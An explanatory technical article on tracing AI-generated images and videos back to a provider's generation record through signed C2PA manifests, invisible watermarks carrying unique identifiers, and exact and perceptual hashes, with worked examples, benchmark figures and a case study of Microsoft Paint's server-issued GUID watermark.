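# Tracing AI-generated images and video after editing: identifiers, descriptions and similarity search

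## How a generated image or video can be traced to its record

A company that runs an image or video generator, called the provider here, can keep a record of each item its system produces. The system may make pictures from scratch or edit ones that users upload. Tracing means starting with a copy found online and locating its record. The volumes can be large, and Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* put the number of images and videos that carry its hidden SynthID signal at more than 100 billion in May 2026.

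Suppose someone asks a generator for a photograph of a burning bridge, crops away 10% of the result, types a caption on it, takes a screenshot with a phone and posts the screenshot on a social network. The posted image is an edited copy, meaning a file derived from the generator's output through changes like these. A viewer would call it the same picture, but it is a new file, because the phone made it from the pixels on its screen and took nothing else from the generator's file.

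In December 2025, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in northwest England, a picture that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, and 1News (2025) reported delays to 32 services. The inspection found that the bridge was sound but could not establish where the picture came from. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note on the incident by the law firm CMS, said that the picture's precise origin was still unverified and that the use of AI was only suspected.

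### Which system, which output, which account

"Where did this come from?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

- **Which system?** Did this provider's generator make the picture? A mark that is identical on every output is enough to answer.
- **Which output?** Of all the pictures the generator has made, which one is this? Here the provider needs something that differs from one output to the next.
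- **Which account?** Who asked for it? The provider needs a link from the output, or from a mark in it, to an account.

Researchers often draw only part of this distinction. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for generated content, separates model attribution (which generator) from user attribution (which individual) but has no separate heading for the output. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024), the provider gives each user a unique watermark, puts it in everything that user generates, and attributes a found picture to the user whose watermark matches best. Such a provider could name the account that generated the burning bridge picture without having stored anything about the picture, but it would not know which of the account's pictures it was or when the user made it.

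Public checking tools mostly identify only the system that generated an image or video. The tool described in OpenAI's *Content provenance* can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation for an image whose signed metadata is intact. When only the watermark is left, the model and the time may both be missing. OpenAI also tells users not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result.

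Even confirmation that an image came from a particular AI system can mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack in which someone asks an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool then accurately labels the result as AI-modified. Someone could do this to discredit a news photograph of a real bridge fire, and a checker that reported only "made or edited with AI" would help them. Details of the output, such as the picture the user uploaded and the region the tool changed, would expose the trick.

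### The generation record

A generation record is what a provider stores about one output. It might include an identifier, the time, the model version, the prompt, the account, and either a copy of the output or a fingerprint, which is a value computed from the output. A provider's archive is the collection of all its generation records. Providers differ in what they keep, which limits what can be learned from a record. For example, if a record doesn't include the account, finding that record does not lead to a user.

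Young and colleagues describe a similar arrangement. The provider stores a signed description of each file in one database. A second database holds the reference number hidden in each file's watermark, and a third holds the files' fingerprints. Each entry in the second and third databases points to the matching signed description. The scheme is the same for video but needs more storage, because a provider may want fingerprints of many frames and of the soundtrack.

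Someone with the screenshot can use the record only if something in the screenshot links it to the right entry. Metadata, a watermark or a fingerprint can do that.

### Metadata and manifests

Metadata is data about a file, stored in the file itself or in a separate record. For example, cameras write the date and camera settings into photographs, and anyone with the right software can change them. A manifest is metadata that is signed to protect against such changes. It contains statements about a file's origin and edits, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body.

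A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a digital signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements, for example that a tool created the image. The claim ties the assertions to the signer, and the signature makes later tampering evident. Every manifest must include two particular assertions. One lists the actions that the signer says were performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other, which matters more here, is the hard binding. It ties the manifest to the file cryptographically, typically through a hash, a short value computed from exact bytes that changes completely if any byte changes.

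In the example, the generator writes the manifest into the file when it delivers the picture, and a checker later reads the manifest and tests the signature and the hash. After the 10% crop, the picture no longer matches the hash, and the screenshot then produces a new file without the manifest. An editing program that supports the standard could have preserved the link to the original after the crop by writing a new manifest that lists the original as its "parent", but there is no comparable remedy for a screenshot.

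Uploading an image or video can also strip or break its metadata, as can downloading it, changing its file format, resizing it or taking a screenshot, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Labelling after upload varies by platform. In a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the test images and videos from OpenAI's models, while other platforms had significant gaps, according to a summary by IPTC, the press-industry body behind a widely used metadata standard for photographs. In the example, however, the screenshot comes before the upload, so the manifest is lost before the platform can read it.

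### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound. A visible watermark, such as a logo in the corner, is easier to remove and to fake. An encoder program changes pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and a decoder program checks for the pattern. The pattern may show only that a file came from the provider's system, or it may carry a payload, a string of bits that can serve as an identifier. The payload can matter even for identifying which system made a picture. OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID in its images, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) notes that when several companies share one watermarking service, the payload has to distinguish between them.

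In the burning bridge example, the provider embeds the watermark just before delivery, and a decoder later searches the posted screenshot for it. The crop is the most likely of the edits to prevent the decoder from finding the watermark, but none of them is certain to.

Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID at Google DeepMind, compared it with seven rival watermarks. They watermarked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of everyday change at random strengths, and set each detector so that it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest changes. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners was still detectable in every image after overlays such as text and logos, and in 99.98% after spatial changes such as crops and rotations. The rivals were also detected in more than 99% of images after overlays, but their detection rates after spatial changes ranged from about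 25% to 84%. Cropping is therefore a much bigger obstacle for an investigator than an added caption, at least if the provider uses one of the weaker schemes.

Detecting a watermark is also easier than reading it. Under the harshest combinations of changes, Gowal and colleagues detected the SynthID watermark in about 98% of images but recovered only about 89% of the payload bits, which leaves about 14 wrong bits on average in a 136-bit payload. If the identifier were stored without any redundancy, these errors would make it unreadable, and the provider could tell that the image carried its watermark but not which image it was.

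These measurements come from the system's own developer, and independent evidence on other systems is less favorable. GDN Online carried a Reuters analysis of the checker that Meta previewed in July 2026 for its image generator, Muse Image. The checker verified all 40 original images but failed on 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. These crops removed far more than the 10% in the example, but cropping a picture this much is ordinary.

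Watermarks have also survived outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated as screenshots on several platforms, and its watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

### Fingerprints and embeddings

A fingerprint is any value computed from the content itself to find similar content. The provider adds nothing to the picture, so an editor has no mark to strip out. One kind of fingerprint, the perceptual hash, is a short string of bits computed so that images that look alike get similar strings.

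The other kind is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an image. Developers train the network so that the lists, treated as points in space, are close together for related images and far apart for unrelated ones. To compare two images, a system measures the distance between their embeddings and reports a match if their similarity is above a set level, called the match threshold.

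When the provider generates the image of the burning bridge, it computes a fingerprint of the image and stores it in the generation record. Later, it computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and searches its archive for the nearest entries. The crop and the caption each make the screenshot's fingerprint less similar to the stored one. If together they push the similarity below the match threshold, the search fails to link the screenshot to its record.

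Lowering the threshold would find more edited copies, but it would also produce more false matches. Other users have probably asked for burning bridges, and some of their pictures will look much like this one, so the search could link the screenshot to the wrong picture. Gowal and colleagues consider similarity search more prone to false matches than to missing true copies. Fingerprints also work only for someone with access to the archive, so this kind of search tends to stay inside the company. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), for example, describes internal reverse-image and audio search for tracing videos to its Sora generator.

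If the provider keeps a copy of the manifest in a database, a watermark or fingerprint can be used to find it after a platform has removed the original. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* recommends this arrangement, and Young and colleagues tested it on paper against a long list of attacks. C2PA gives a hypothetical example similar to the burning bridge. An illustrator generates a picture of a monument being destroyed by a flood, and a troublemaker posts a screenshot of it as news. The platforms strip the manifest, but a reader's browser finds the watermark, fetches the stored manifest and shows that the picture came from an AI tool.

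### AI detectors

An AI detector, which is trained on real and synthetic pictures, estimates from a new picture's appearance whether it is synthetic, without needing a record. Gowal and colleagues stress that this is a different task from establishing origin. Even a detector that was always right would only classify the picture of the burning bridge as synthetic and perhaps suggest a model. It could not identify the specific output or the account that generated it.

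Detectors also make mistakes. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could reach roughly 95% accuracy on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had precision below 70% on difficult test sets, meaning that more than 30% of the pictures flagged as synthetic were not. They also worry that the best detectors' mistakes will do the most damage because people will trust those detectors most.

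Most of the press calls SynthID an "AI content detector", including Romero (2026), whose *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* reports the tool's worldwide release in October 2026. The name can mislead, because SynthID looks for a watermark and does not judge appearances. Failing to find one doesn't show whether the picture is real. OpenAI likewise warns that a picture its own checker reports as "not detected" may have lost its metadata or watermark, been made before the company added such signals, or come from another company's model.

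### Models that people run privately

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-source image generator and run it at home. No provider receives the request, so no generation record is created and no tracing method can find one. If the image of the burning bridge had come from such a model, an investigator could read the metadata, test for every known watermark and search every provider's archive, and would find no record, just as with a genuine photograph.

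Watermarks built into the model itself are a partial exception. *SoK* describes how developers can add them so that the model's outputs carry the signal wherever it runs. Such a signal could identify the model, provided the person running it had not disabled or removed the watermark, but it would not lead to a stored output or an account. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no such signals, and they treat AI detectors as the main defence against it.

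## Unique identifiers and how they travel with an image

A unique identifier is a number or string that a provider assigns to only one output. If the provider of the burning bridge picture filed its record under a unique identifier, and that identifier is still readable in the screenshot, finding the record takes a single lookup, whether the archive holds a thousand pictures or a hundred billion. The provider has to issue identifiers that never repeat and ensure that they survive editing intact.

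### Issuing the numbers

The simplest way to assign identifiers is to number the outputs in order, which keeps the identifiers short. A 37-bit number is enough for 100 billion outputs, roughly as many as Google has marked with SynthID. But the servers that generate images must either share one counter or each receive a block of numbers in advance. Sequential numbers also let someone who makes one picture on Monday and another on Tuesday estimate the provider's daily output by subtracting the first number from the second, and anyone who knows one valid number can guess others.

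Random numbers avoid these problems, because each server can generate one without coordinating with the others. The usual format is the universally unique identifier (UUID), which Microsoft calls a globally unique identifier (GUID). It is 128 bits long and usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. In the random version, 6 of the bits indicate the format and the other 122 are random. A newer version begins with the time of creation, which keeps records in date order but lets anyone who reads the number see when it was created.

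Two servers can still pick the same number by chance. Suppose a provider draws n numbers from N equally likely values. Its outputs form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/N chance of matching, so the expected number of matching pairs is about

n²/2N.

When the result is far below 1, it is also roughly the probability that there will be any collision at all. For 100 billion outputs (n = 10¹¹) the formula gives:

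| Random bits | Possible values (N) | Expected colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.5 billion |
| 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 2,200 |
| 122 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

With 122 random bits, chance collisions are so unlikely that software bugs are the bigger concern. With 40 random bits, about 9% of the outputs would share their number with at least one other output, even though there are 1.1 trillion 40-bit numbers, eleven times as many as the provider needs. These collisions happen only because the numbers are drawn at random, so a provider that wants short identifiers has to assign them in order, or at least check each new one against those already in use.

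For a benchmark in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) gave 200 audio recordings random 16-bit numbers without checking for duplicates, and two recordings got the same number. The formula gives about 0.3 expected matching pairs in this case, or roughly a one in four chance of a collision.

Since September 2024, the C2PA standard has had a dedicated UUID-based format for manifest identifiers. According to the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the September 2024 release also added a procedure for handling manifests with matching identifiers. The identifier belongs to the manifest, not the picture, so when an editing program writes a new manifest after a crop, that manifest has a new identifier. A provider that wants one stable number for the picture therefore also needs to put it somewhere else, such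 as in a watermark.

### Fitting a number into the pixels

Metadata has room for a UUID together with the time, the model and the whole prompt, and software reads the UUID back exactly or not at all. A watermark can outlast the metadata, but the pixels have little room for a hidden number, and edits damage individual bits of it.

Adobe's TrustMark, an open watermark, shows how developers use that room. Its encoder shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, computes a faint pattern that carries the bits, stretches the pattern to full size and adds it to the original picture. In training, the developers randomly cropped, compressed, blurred and recolored the marked pictures so that the decoder would learn to read the bits despite such edits. Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023), in *TrustMark*, tested two versions on three sets of images. Before any edits, the decoder read essentially every bit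 correctly. After random edits, it got 95–96% of the bits right in the version tuned for picture quality and 97% in the more balanced version, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer payloads reduced picture quality and accuracy.

A lookup needs every bit of the number to be correct, so an accuracy of 95% is not enough on its own. TrustMark therefore uses part of its message for error correction. In the mode that Kazempourradi and colleagues used, its 100 bits consist of a 61-bit payload, 35 parity bits and 4 bits that indicate the version. The encoder computes the parity bits from the payload, and the decoder uses them to find and repair up to five wrong bits. That limit equals the average damage that Bui and colleagues measured in the quality-tuned version, but the damage varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Since no image can score above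 100%, most edited images must have had few errors, while a minority had far too many to repair.

A UUID doesn't fit into 61 bits, so a provider using this mode could either number its outputs in order or accept a few collisions and resolve them by other means.

*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark from Microsoft researchers that hides 256 bits in each picture, made up of a 128-bit UUID and error correction. The researchers tested it with 14 kinds of edit, including crops that removed up to a quarter of the picture. After most kinds of edit, they recovered the complete UUID from more than 99% of the images. The lowest rate was 92.7%, for AI-generated pictures after JPEG compression. The 256-bit message altered the pictures somewhat more than a 100-bit message did. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how close the marked picture is to the original, fell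 from about 51 decibels to 48, still better than TrustMark's figures in the same study.

I would not choose between watermarks on their developers' figures alone.

In the test by Xu and colleagues, InvisMark kept 97.5–99.5% of its bits after JPEG compression, and TrustMark kept about 90–93%. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both with milder compression and partly different photographs, TrustMark's quality-tuned version did better, keeping 99.9% of its bits while InvisMark kept 91.9%. They also found that the same marked file could produce different bits on two kinds of processor because the software converted colors differently.

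An identifier with some wrong bits can still be matched without error correction if someone already suspects which picture it belongs to. They can compare the decoded bits with that picture's number and accept a near match. Meta's Pixel Seal hides 256 bits without error correction. At one strength setting in the same benchmark, 98.8% of its bits survived ordinary JPEG compression. All 256 were correct in only 31.8% of the images, but every image passed the near-match test.

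An investigator who has only the screenshot doesn't know which number to check, and has to compare the decoded bits with every number in the archive. The benchmark's threshold allowed a one in a million chance of a false match per number, so a search through a million numbers could produce about one false match on average. A stricter threshold can prevent this. If the numbers are random and an unmarked picture decodes to random bits, requiring 200 of the 256 bits to agree keeps the chance of any false match below one in ten million, even against 100 billion numbers. Pixel Seal's average of 98.8% corresponds to about 253 correct bits. A long random number therefore doesn't need parity bits if the company is willing to search for the nearest number instead of looking up a single entry.

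The coin-flip assumption is optimistic, though. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's decoder reported a valid message in 5.9–15.3% of unmarked photographs, depending on the version, when they counted each photograph once across four variants. Error correction contributes because it changes bits that are close to a valid message into that message, and the noise in an unmarked photograph sometimes produces such bits.

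A wrong number does more harm when more of the possible numbers are in use. If a provider has assigned 100 billion random 61-bit numbers, only about one in 23 million possible values is in use, so a wrong number will almost always match no record. If it has instead numbered 100 billion outputs in sequence using 37 bits, 73% of the values are in use, and a wrong number will usually lead to the record of somebody else's picture. A provider that saves bits by numbering in sequence should therefore use some of them to detect errors.

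### Microsoft Paint and Photos

Someone who generates pictures on their own computer may still leave a record with a provider. Microsoft's Paint can generate images with a model that runs on the PC itself, at least on the models that Microsoft sells as Copilot+ PCs. The software developer Xusheng Li took the program apart in August 2026 and found that it nevertheless obtains an identifier from Microsoft for each request. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, and a report by CyberInsider on the findings describe the process:

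1. The user types a prompt and picks a style, and Paint sends both to a Microsoft server for moderation.
2. The server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the prompt, and a separate GUID called the watermarkId.
3. The model on the PC generates the picture.
4. Paint hides the watermarkId in the pixels.
5. Paint also writes the same GUID into the picture's manifest, where it names the watermarking method as com.microsoft.invismark.1.

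The hidden message is 18 bytes (144 bits) long. It consists of a fixed marker byte, the 16 bytes of the GUID, and a checksum byte, which is the sum of the GUID's bytes modulo 256. The encoder must place every bit in the picture at least three times. This repetition would let a decoder take a majority vote on each bit, and the marker and checksum would let it reject most misreadings. If an unmarked picture decoded to random bits, it would pass both checks about once in 65,536 attempts.

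The method's name suggests a link to the InvisMark research, but InvisMark's published recovery rates may not apply to this method because Xu and colleagues tested a 256-bit message with a different form of error correction.

Turning off Paint's visible watermark, a small Copilot logo in the corner, doesn't affect the hidden number. If the hidden watermark fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture. Photos, which uses the same mechanism for its own AI features, delivers the picture anyway and only logs the error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

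Li's analysis shows that a server issues the GUID just after receiving the prompt, and that the GUID ends up in the picture. The analysis covers the software on the PC, so it cannot show what Microsoft stores on its servers or for how long. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) went further and called the GUID a "per user tracking tag". CyberInsider, however, concluded that it appears to be unique to a single generation and does not persist for a user or device. Tom's Hardware warned readers not to confuse it with the GDID, a Windows identifier that does stay with a device.

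The GUID alone doesn't identify anyone, and two pictures by the same person have different GUIDs. Microsoft could connect a GUID to a person only through a record that stores it alongside an account or device. Office Watch gives reasons to think such a record is possible. The local image generator requires a Microsoft account, Paint sends the previous prompt's identifier with the next request, and Microsoft says on a support page that it collects user and device identifiers with prompts to prevent abuse. So Microsoft probably could make the connection, but nobody outside the company has shown that it does.

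The reports by CyberInsider, Tom's Hardware and Office Watch contain no reply from Microsoft. The company had already disclosed that it filters prompts online and attaches manifests to the pictures. According to Office Watch, however, Microsoft did not mention on its support page that the manifest contains a unique identifier or that the pixels carry it too. Office Watch asked Microsoft to state how long it keeps the link between prompts and GUIDs, and who can look it up.

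The server issues the GUID before the PC generates the picture, so the record it creates at that moment can include the prompt and the time but not a fingerprint of the picture. Some GUIDs will have no picture because the generation failed. To check later that a picture belongs to its GUID, Microsoft would have to add a fingerprint or a copy of the picture to the record after the PC has finished.

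### Recovering a lost manifest

Microsoft can look up its own GUIDs, but a reader who sees a screenshot online usually doesn't know which company to ask. C2PA has standardized a way to find a picture's manifest from the picture itself, using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint called a soft binding. A soft binding can survive edits that break the hard binding, the exact hash described earlier.

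The provider has to prepare for this when it makes the picture. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's recommended procedure, the provider first adds a watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where to find the manifest. It then computes a fingerprint, records the watermark and fingerprint in the manifest, signs the manifest, writes it into the file and stores another copy online. The watermark has to come before the hard binding, because it changes the pixels and would otherwise invalidate the hash.

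Suppose that a reader's browser supports the standard and the reader comes across the burning bridge screenshot. Recovery then goes as follows.

1. The browser finds no manifest in the file, so it looks for a soft binding. It runs the watermark decoders available to it, and one of them reads an identifier.
2. The browser uses C2PA's public list of algorithms to identify the method. In September 2026 the list had 53 entries, of which 44 were watermarks and 9 were fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues.
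3. It sends the identifier and the name of the algorithm to a resolution service, which accepts such requests in a standard form called the Soft Binding Resolution API.
4. The service finds the matching manifest in a manifest repository, a searchable database, and returns it. The reply may include earlier manifests too, since C2PA keeps all the manifests for one file together in what it calls a manifest store.
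5. The browser compares the screenshot's fingerprint with the one in the manifest and verifies the signature.

According to Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024), this arrangement was meant to let vendors compete with different watermarks while browsers and apps retrieved manifests from all of them in the same way. Digimarc sells watermarks and co-chaired the C2PA task force on them with Adobe. A common list and request format achieve part of this goal, but a reader's browser may still lack the decoder for a watermark that its vendor can read. Most of the fingerprints on the list are proprietary services, and Kazempourradi and colleagues found only one that is an open standard for several kinds of media, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC).

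The recovered manifest describes the original picture, so its hash will not match the screenshot and cannot confirm that the picture is unchanged. C2PA therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. Since May 2025, the standard has also let an editing program record in a new manifest that it found the parent through a soft binding.

Recovery also works only if the manifest has been stored. The Content Authenticity Initiative points out that a photojournalist worried about privacy may decide to store nothing online. In that case, even a perfect watermark can't be used to recover the manifest.

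Using both kinds of soft binding, watermarks and fingerprints, helps because one can succeed on copies where the other fails. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied the same set of 35 changes to marked images, ranging from light compression to crops that kept only 30% of each side. A watermark, a fingerprint or both succeeded for 69% of the copies. Neither worked for the other 31%, so a lost manifest can be unrecoverable even when the provider has done everything right, though many of these changes are harsher than those in the burning bridge example.

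### A valid number on the wrong image

The number decoded from a picture sometimes belongs to a different picture. The decoder may misread the number as another valid one, or someone may have deliberately copied the watermark from another picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that researchers have copied open-source watermarks this way.

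A genuine news photograph of a flood could carry the number of the AI-generated burning bridge picture. Looking up that number would return the bridge picture's manifest, which records that an AI tool made the picture. Checking the signature wouldn't reveal the error, because the manifest is unaltered and its signature is valid. If someone had copied the manifest into the photograph's file instead, the hard binding would reveal the error because the hash wouldn't match. But when a manifest is recovered through a watermark, the hash isn't expected to match anyway, so the checker needs another way to tell whether the picture and the manifest belong together.

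Xu and colleagues consider copying a watermark onto another picture a more serious threat than removing one. A copied watermark gives a picture false evidence of its origin, rather than just leaving it without any. They propose storing a fingerprint of the original picture in the manifest and rejecting the match if the found picture's fingerprint is too different. The Content Authenticity Initiative includes the same comparison in its procedure to catch both copied and misread watermarks. In the example, the flood looks nothing like the burning bridge, so the check rejects the match.

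This fingerprint check is less likely to produce a false match than a fingerprint search, because it compares the picture with a single record rather than the whole archive. Suppose that two unrelated pictures have a one in ten million chance of matching. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a search of their 98,985 images would then produce about one false match per hundred queries. At the same rate, a search of 100 billion images would produce about 10,000 false matches per query. When the watermark has already picked out one record, the provider could tolerate a false-match rate of one in a thousand. It can therefore set the match threshold low enough to accept genuine copies that have been heavily edited.

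The provider should compute the stored fingerprint after it adds the watermark. Watermarks are faint, but in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, adding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC fingerprints of 62% of images so much that they no longer matched the originals. A provider that stored the fingerprint of the unmarked image could therefore reject its own outputs.

Xu and colleagues also suggest putting the fingerprint in the watermark, next to the identifier. A checker could then detect a mismatch without contacting a database, but the extra bits would again leave less room for the identifier and its error correction.

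The check works less well when the two pictures look alike. If someone copied the number from one picture of a burning bridge to another with a similar composition, the fingerprints might be close enough to pass. The check could also wrongly reject a genuine copy that shows only a small corner of the original. A failed check is therefore a reason to compare the pictures by eye, if the provider has kept a copy of the original, before concluding that someone copied the number.

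## Exact hashes and perceptual hashes

When a copy has lost both its manifest and its watermark, the provider can still look it up by its content. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of the file, but a perceptual hash can also find edited ones.

### Looking up an exact copy

To prepare for exact lookups, the provider runs every output through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. It stores each hash in a table next to the location of the generation record. When someone submits a file, the provider hashes it the same way and looks up the result. The computer can go almost straight to the right entry without comparing the file with the rest of the archive.

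False matches are practically impossible. For 100 billion outputs with 256-bit hashes, the expected number of colliding pairs, n²/2N, is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The provider therefore doesn't need a match threshold or a person to check the results.

However, any change to the file makes the lookup fail. Suppose someone resaves the burning bridge picture as a JPEG of slightly lower quality. The two pictures look the same, but about half of the 256 bits in the hash change. That is as many as for a completely different picture, so the provider can't search for similar hashes either. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, note that just changing the encoding settings gives a media file completely different binary content.

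Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file helps a little, because the hash then stays the same after edits that don't change any pixels, such as removing the metadata or converting a PNG to another lossless format. But JPEG compression, resizing, cropping and captioning all change the pixels and therefore the hash. The differences in color conversion that Kazempourradi and colleagues found between processors would change it too, so a provider could fail to match an untouched file with itself if the file was decoded on different processors.

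For video, the provider can hash each segment separately. If someone cuts off the end of a clip without re-encoding the rest, the remaining segments can still match. Re-encoding, which is usual when people distribute video, changes the hash of every segment.

### Proof that a file is unchanged

An exact hash is much better than a perceptual hash at showing that nothing in a file has changed. C2PA's hard binding uses exact hashes for this purpose, and C2PA's implementation guidance recommends SHA-256 unless there is a compelling reason to choose another algorithm.

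The signer can't hash the whole file, because the manifest usually sits inside it and can't contain a hash of itself. Under C2PA, the signer lists the parts to leave out and hashes everything else. Listing the parts to hash turned out to be unsafe, because an attacker could add material outside them and change what viewers saw without changing the hash.

A hard binding for video can hold separate hashes for different parts of the file, so a player can check each part as it arrives without first downloading the whole video.

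A social network breaks the hard binding just by displaying a smaller version of a picture, so a failed check doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. A successful check is much more informative. Suppose a file has lost its manifest, but its watermark leads to a copy of the manifest in the provider's database. Young and colleagues would report a high-confidence match only if the file's hash also agreed with the one in that manifest. The hashes can agree when a platform has removed the manifest but left the rest of the file alone. If the hashes disagree, they would have low confidence in the match and at most report that the file is a modified version.

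### How a perceptual hash works

A perceptual hash describes the broad layout of a picture and ignores most fine detail. Young and colleagues sort the algorithms into those that divide the picture into squares, those that describe it as waves, and those that use machine learning. The widely used pHash belongs to the wave group. It would process the burning bridge picture as follows.

1. **Shrink the picture** to 32 by 32 pixels. The original resolution no longer matters, and most fine detail disappears.
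2. **Convert it to gray.** This leaves 1,024 brightness values.
3. **Apply a frequency transform**, the discrete cosine transform. It describes the same picture as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns, each made of light and dark bands. Slow waves with broad bands capture the layout, such as a bright sky above a dark river. Fast waves capture texture.
4. **Keep the 64 slowest waves**, from eight horizontal and eight vertical frequencies.
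5. **Compare each wave's strength with the median** of the 64. Write 1 if it is above the median and 0 if it is not.

If f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 31, the strength of a wave is, up to a constant factor,

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u/64] · cos[π(2y + 1)v/64].

Here u is the number of half-waves across the picture and v is the number from top to bottom. For the 64 slowest waves, both run from 0 to 7.

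Some edits barely affect the hash. Making every pixel 20% brighter multiplies every F and the median by 1.2, so no bit changes unless some pixels were already close to white. JPEG compression mostly discards fast waves, which pHash ignores.

### Comparing two hashes

To compare two perceptual hashes, a system counts the positions where their bits differ, called the Hamming distance. A smaller distance means the pictures are more similar, and the match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

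The example below uses 16-bit hashes so that the differences are easy to see.

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| Burning bridge, as stored | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Re-encoded copy | 1011 0110 1110 0001 | 2 |
| Unrelated lighthouse | 0110 1011 0100 1101 | 8 |

With a threshold of 3, the system reports the re-encoded copy as a match and rejects the lighthouse. The lighthouse differs in half of the bits, the average for unrelated pictures if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

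Sixteen bits would be far too few for a real archive. Of the 65,536 possible hashes, 697 are within a distance of 3 of any given hash, so an unrelated picture has about a 1% chance of matching. A search through 1,000 pictures would return about 11 false matches. With 256 bits and a threshold of 30, the same calculation gives a chance of about 10⁻³⁸ per picture. Real pictures match by accident far more often, because many of them share a similar layout.

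### PhotoDNA, PDQ and ISCC

**PhotoDNA** is Microsoft's perceptual hash and the standard tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse. Its hashes are 144 bytes (1,152 bits) long. Microsoft controls access to it, and its inner workings and match thresholds are not widely documented. McKeown and Buchanan had to leave it out of their tests. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that its license covers only child-safety work, so a provider couldn't use it to trace ordinary outputs.

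**PDQ** is Meta's open alternative. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced its release and describes how platforms share hashes of terrorist propaganda so that others can remove the same content. PDQ works much like pHash, but it starts from a 64 by 64 picture and keeps 256 bits. It also gives each picture a quality score, so that a system can skip pictures too plain to hash reliably. Meta's technical paper, as quoted in a PDQ package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, leaves the matching threshold to the system's designer but reports good results with distances of 30, 20 or less. Unrelated pictures differ by 128 bits on average.

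Meta also offers two ways to apply PDQ to video. TMK+PDQF combines information from the frames and their timing into one signature, which Meta says is 256 kilobytes. The simpler vPDQ keeps a separate hash for each sampled frame and measures how many similar frames two clips share. Kazempourradi and colleagues sampled one frame per second and counted two frames as similar if their hashes differed by at most 31 bits.

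**ISCC**, the open standard on C2PA's list of algorithms, became ISO 24138 in May 2024, as NISO's *Introducing the Newest ISO Identifier Standard* (2024) reported. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate International Standard Content Code (ISCC)*, a full code contains three 64-bit similarity hashes and an exact checksum of the file, and software can compare each part separately. The image hash resembles pHash but first trims any plain border. It is 64 bits long by default, with a 256-bit option. No fixed threshold suits every collection, so Kazempourradi and colleagues set one for each hash using pictures that should not match.

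Computing these hashes is cheap. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that hashing a million images with PDQ costs about $1.29 in rented computing time, not counting decoding the files. At that rate, hashing 100 billion outputs would cost about $129,000, and the hashes would take up 3.2 terabytes.

The provider also has to get the same hash from the same picture years later, perhaps on different hardware. When Kazempourradi and colleagues hashed 200 identical files on two kinds of computer, PDQ, pHash and ISCC gave the same bits every time. wHash, also called Wavehash, produced different hashes on the two kinds of computer for 14% of the files, in the worst case differing by 31 of 64 bits. Switching to a better algorithm later can also be difficult. Young and colleagues warn that a provider may be unable to convert its old hashes and would then need copies of the original pictures to compute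 new ones.

### How well perceptual hashes survive edits

McKeown and Buchanan tested perceptual hashes on one million photographs from Flickr. They modified 250,000 of them in seven ways and compared each result with its original. They also compared each photograph in the full collection with 50 others chosen at random, to measure how much the hashes of unrelated pictures differ. The table gives the average share of hash bits that differed. NeuralHash, which Apple developed to detect child abuse images, uses a neural network.

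| Change | pHash (64 bits) | PDQ (256 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlarging to 150% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Shrinking to a Windows thumbnail | 2.5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Adding a logo and text in a corner | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from every side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
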